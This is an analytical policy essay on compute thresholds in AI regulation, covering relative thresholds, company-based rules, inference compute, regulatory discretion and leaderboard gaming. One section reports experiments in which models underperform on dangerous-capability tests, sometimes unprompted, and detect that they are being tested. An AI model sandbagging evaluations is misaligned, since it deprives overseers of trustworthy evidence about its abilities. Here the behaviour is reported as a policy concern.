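EU negotiators set the 10^25 FLOP threshold just below the training compute of the leading models of 2023, and it will soon cover many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. For the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the forecast is 45 to 148 models, with a median of 81. The paper also forecasts that the number of new models above each threshold will rise every year.

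Epoch AI expects faster growth at 10^26 FLOP. It projects about 30 notable models above that threshold at the start of 2027, with scenarios from 10 to 80, and over 200 at the start of 2030. Steady growth between those projections would give a little over 100 at the end of 2028, which is above Kumar and Manning's median but within their range. Epoch AI counts only notable models, and warns that this count misses many models once a threshold falls far behind the largest runs. In May 2025, it knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP, of which only 156 were notable.

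### Thresholds that move

The obvious remedy is to let officials revise the threshold. The European Commission has had this power from the start but had not used it by September 2026. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites a survey in which US federal agencies were more likely to review their rules when reviews were set at fixed intervals. The paper also suggests letting an agency change a threshold first and take comments afterwards. But every review gives companies another chance to lobby, as Microsoft did when it asked for a threshold of 10^26.

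Officials would also have to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold over time. *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains that better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because developers need less compute to build an equally capable model. But better algorithms and cheaper chips also make it easier for small companies to reach the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. If algorithmic progress has the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to about 6 × 10^23 after three years to keep covering models with the same abilities. Some researchers have proposed making this adjustment automatic, much as economists correct prices for inflation, but they don't agree on how to measure algorithmic progress.

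A relative threshold changes with the size of the largest training run, rather than staying at a fixed amount of compute. Kumar and Manning find that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run to date would capture a median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. That count is far steadier than the count under a fixed threshold, though Epoch AI's scenarios for the number of notable models that close to the largest run in 2030 range from 3 to 56.

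The drawback is that one company's duties depend on another's spending. Suppose the law covers any model trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run, and a company called Cedar trains a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The law covers Cedar's model only while the largest run is below 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Largest run to date | Threshold | Is Cedar's model covered? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes |
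| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (about the size of Grok 4's) | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | No |
| 2 × 10^27 FLOP | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | No |

Cedar's model and any danger it poses are the same in every row. The leader can't escape the threshold by using less compute, because the threshold is always set below its run. Cedar, however, can escape by waiting. The largest runs have grown about 4.6-fold a year, and at that rate a model at twice the threshold would fall below it in five or six months. A law that fixed each model's status when training began would remove the reason to wait.

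A relative threshold also requires someone to know the size of the largest run, which the leading companies no longer publish. A regulator could learn it confidentially, but anyone could then calculate it by multiplying the published threshold by ten. Epoch AI already uses a relative rule for its list, testing whether a model cost at least 1% as much as the most expensive one, but it relies on its own estimates and no legal duties depend on the result.

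Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) proposes a different moving threshold, which would cover models in the top percentiles on regularly updated benchmarks, with separate thresholds for different kinds of model. This would track ability more closely than compute does. But adding weak models would bring more of the existing ones under the law. If it covered the top tenth of 100 models and other developers then added 100 poor ones, it would cover 20 models instead of 10. Developers near the threshold would also benefit from scoring badly.

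### Compute as a first filter

Cohere's paper draws on an essay by Sara Hooker, who then led the company's research lab. Hooker called fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", as quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. She argues that compute doesn't determine a model's ability, because better data, better designs and refinements after training can all improve a model without much more compute. Risk also depends on more than ability, including what the training data contained and where people use the model. Cohere compares a compute threshold to judging electrical danger by wattage, regardless of whether the current runs through a refrigerator or a dangling live wire.

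One of its examples is Falcon 180B, which much smaller models such as Llama 3 8B outperformed. Because this example compares parameters rather than compute, it somewhat overstates the problem for compute thresholds. Falcon has about 22 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B, but Llama's developer trained it on about four times as many tokens, so it took roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold reduction can still move a model from above a threshold to below it.

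Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for ability and an even cruder one for risk, but argue that Hooker misjudges what a threshold is for. In their design, training compute determines only which developers must notify the government and examine their models. The precautions those developers must take depend on the results. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likewise calls the threshold a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues conclude in their California report that lawmakers shouldn't use training compute alone, and that it may work best as a low-effort initial screen.

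The two sides disagree less about compute than about what should happen when a model crosses a compute threshold. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that when a threshold only makes developers register a model, catching the wrong model means a little extra paperwork. If the same threshold could block a release, the mistake would be more serious and compute would have to be a much better proxy.

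This addresses the complaint about harmless large models but not the one about capable small ones. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small reasoning model that beat many leading models at coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, judge that it almost certainly fell below 10^26 FLOP. Heim and Koessler had advised regulators to count only pre-training, partly because they thought later improvements were unlikely to advance a model by several generations. The EU's decision to count later training as well now looks sounder than that advice.

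A light first step also discourages gaming. A developer will go to some trouble to avoid a threshold that brings many duties at once, as French employers did at 50 employees, but it has much less reason to avoid one that requires only a form. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* mentions proposals for several tiers of duties and for monitoring compute below the main threshold. If the EU required a short notice of planned compute at 5 × 10^24 FLOP, for example, the Commission would have a record of the original plan of every developer that later stopped at 9 × 10^24. Some developers might then stop just below 5 × 10^24, but they would give up nearly half their compute to avoid filing a short notice.

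### Whether tests reward bad scores

When evaluation results determine which precautions a developer must take, the developer benefits from a low score. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* warns that developers might train models to underperform on known tests of dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities at all if finding one brings new duties.

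Deliberate underperformance, or "sandbagging", is technically possible. Experiments since 2024 have shown that developers can make a model fail chosen tests of dangerous knowledge while it performs normally on others. They have also shown that some models underperform without being told to when a high score would lead to an outcome they act to avoid. Newer models can also often detect that they are being tested. No company is publicly known to have used sandbagging to escape a law, but few laws have yet given companies a reason to.

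A company can't easily hide its model's coding ability from officials while advertising it to customers. But no company advertises help with making a pathogen, so the market offers no such protection where regulators need it most. Basing testing requirements on compute helps, because a developer can't then avoid the next test by doing badly on the last one. It also helps if outsiders choose the tests and try to bring out hidden abilities by training the model further.

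Outsiders can also check whether a rule covers a company. An earlier AI law in New York let companies decide this for themselves, and researchers later found very little compliance. Bommasani and colleagues cite that law as a reason to ask of any threshold whether someone outside the company can check it. Evaluation results are easier for outsiders to check than training compute, because another laboratory with access to the model can repeat a test.

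### Regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the companies that build the most powerful models instead of classifying the models themselves. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. A covered company would regularly report new abilities and dangers in anything it was training, storing or using.

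This would close several loopholes in the EU's rules. It wouldn't matter whether a distilled student counted as a new model, which pre-training run a product came from, or whether a company ever released its best system. It would also work for models that keep learning after release, whose training totals would never be final. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects such models to make "the model" an outdated unit for regulation.

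A company could try to divide its spending among subsidiaries, but Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators have long experience with this trick. Banking regulators, for instance, check whether companies are under common control, and under labour law the test is whether they operate as one enterprise. An attempt would also be easy to notice, because so few companies could plausibly be at the forefront of AI.

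Relabelling would be harder to catch. A company heading for $1.03 billion in research spending could describe $40 million of engineers' pay as product development instead. Tax credits for research would help, because they give companies a reason to classify spending as research. The sample definition is also loose, since it depends on whether a company foreseeably aims at systems with reasoning comparable to a typical human's.

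The more serious problem is capable companies that spend little. At $2 per chip-hour, DeepSeek's V3 run would have cost about $5 million, half a percent of the $1 billion threshold, although the company's whole research budget was certainly larger. Bommasani and colleagues cite DeepSeek when they advise against generic tests of company size, because such tests can miss important developers and catch large firms that only experiment with AI. A test of AI spending would exclude those large firms but could still miss important developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to serious risks from systems less advanced than the leading ones.

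*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), combines the two approaches. Its proposal would cover a developer that has started training a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training over the past year. The regulator would review the compute threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually replace it with a definition based on capability.

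ARI's rule is weaker because it joins its spending and compute thresholds with "and", a word that also weakened the 2022 chip export controls. Under ARI's test, a company could train two models a year with 9 × 10^25 FLOP each. At Jack Clark's prices, it would spend $126 million to $180 million, well over the $100 million spending threshold, but have no duties because neither run reached 10^26 FLOP. Replacing "and" with "or" would cover that company, but also any firm that spent $100 million on many small models. Lawmakers have to choose between missing the first company and covering the second, and the version with "and" is easier to game.

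### Adding use to the measure

Training thresholds don't count the compute a model uses when it answers, and *Beyond Training* finds no existing threshold that does. Including it is difficult because the total depends on the user. A model with 50 billion active parameters needs about 10^11 FLOP to produce a token. It would use 5 × 10^13 FLOP for a 500-token answer, and about a hundred times as much if it first produced 50,000 tokens of reasoning. A developer could ship the model with a low default reasoning setting and let customers raise it.

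*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) makes the same objection, that such a threshold would depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. A limit on the total compute used to answer questions would therefore catch popular chatbots that handle millions of easy questions, along with the few users who push a model to its limits. The paper also cautions that someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual compute might be unable to make good use of most of it.

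Counting users is simpler. The EU can consider a model's reach when deciding whether to designate it, and the Act presumes that reach is high at 10,000 registered business users in the Union. Heim and Koessler suggest combining user numbers with compute to catch the most widely used models. Few companies would turn customers away to stay under such a limit, but a company could sell through a few resellers and register each as a single user. The count also comes too late to govern training, and the developer of a downloadable model may never know how many users it has. Revenue, which California and New York use, is easier to check but less closely related to risk.

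### What discretion costs

Developers gain much less from keeping a model just under a threshold if regulators and list makers can include it anyway. The European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI's staff can list a model that meets none of the other criteria. Both powers deal with cases the rule makers didn't foresee, but a mistake by the Commission is more serious because it subjects a company to duties backed by heavy fines, while a mistake by Epoch AI's staff makes a national total off by one. Without a public list of systemic-risk models, outsiders can't tell whether the Commission has ever used its power.

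The first drawback of discretion is that it makes decisions harder to predict. A developer can calculate its training compute in advance, but it can't be sure what an official will decide. ARI writes that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Developers who haven't seen the criteria can't design a model to evade them or to satisfy them.

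The second drawback of rules based on judgement is that they give each company a reason to lobby for its own product, as Nvidia did once its sales depended on licences. When the rule is a number, companies lobby to change it for everyone. Handing the judgement to the industry doesn't remove the problem. The US government is considering a self-regulatory body for AI whose rules would bind all leading developers, and Lawfare reports that critics mainly fear the industry would capture the body or the body would stifle developers.

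ARI tries to limit these costs in its own plan. Officials could halt a dangerous activity at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court, where it would need substantial evidence of severe harm.

Lawmakers can also use an anti-avoidance clause, which is a narrower tool. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and it is a crime to split a deposit into smaller ones to avoid the report, even if the money was earned legally. An AI law could similarly ignore any division of a training run, or any transfer of work to another company, whose only real purpose was to stay below the threshold. The EU's rule that later training by the same developer belongs to the same model does part of this without requiring proof of motive. An anti-avoidance clause should not apply to a developer that actually trains a smaller model, because that developer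 has complied with the rule. If officials are unhappy with that result, they need a different threshold.

### Lists and leaderboards

Trackers can't fine anyone, so their remedies mostly consist of showing how they reached a number. They have tried several.

| Remedy | Where | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Epoch AI | Anyone can check a listing, and a developer can see that enough spending earns one |
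| Change log | Epoch AI and the Arena | Epoch AI's leaves out some changes to its criteria; the Arena's dates its rule on preliminary scores |
| Private questions | Artificial Analysis | A larger share since September 2026 has reordered the leading models |
| Testing the public version | The Arena | Llama 4 Maverick dropped from second place to 32nd |
| Publishing every submission | Nowhere among these trackers | The Arena didn't adopt the proposal |
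| Margins of error | The Arena's scores | Wider margins since July 2025 have produced more ties |

Published criteria help honest developers and opportunists equally, so they work best when meeting them takes real achievement. Epoch AI's cost test is weak because a government can pay for a model to meet it. A dated log of rule changes would let readers separate a country's progress from a change in the rules, though it wouldn't fix this weakness. When statistical offices revise a definition, they often publish a figure under both the old and new versions for a year. If Epoch AI had done this, readers would know how many of South Korea's eight models would have qualified under the 2024 criteria.

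Private questions stop a developer from training on the exact test. But if the tester sends them to a model on the developer's own servers, the developer can read them in its logs. The tester can replace the questions after each round, or make developers promise not to keep them. Neither step prevents a developer from buying thousands of similar tasks, which was the allegation against Motif.

If the Arena published every submission, readers would know when a company had tried 27 versions and reported only the best score, and they could discount that score by the 20 points or so that luck might have added. Companies would probably respond by testing more versions elsewhere, with paid raters, and submitting only the favourite. That would still be an improvement, because getting lucky with paid raters would not raise a version's Arena score.

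The Arena could get most of the same benefit without publishing any private scores by letting a developer choose a version using the first 3,000 votes, then discarding those votes and ranking the model only on new ones. A version with a true score of 1400 may win the private contest with a lucky 1420, but its score from new votes will average 1400. The "preliminary" label that the Arena introduced in 2025 warns readers about the problem but leaves the lucky votes in the score. The drawback of discarding them is that the model would have no rank on launch day, when developers most want one.

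Counts of models need margins of error too. Stanford HAI prints a single figure for each country, but it has the data to estimate a range, since revisions raised its total for 2023 by a third in two years. It could have applied the same growth to South Korea's first count for 2025 and printed "5, likely to rise to about 7", which would have prepared readers for the later correction to eight. A range would also have shown that South Korea's third place was more certain than its count, since the next countries had one model each.
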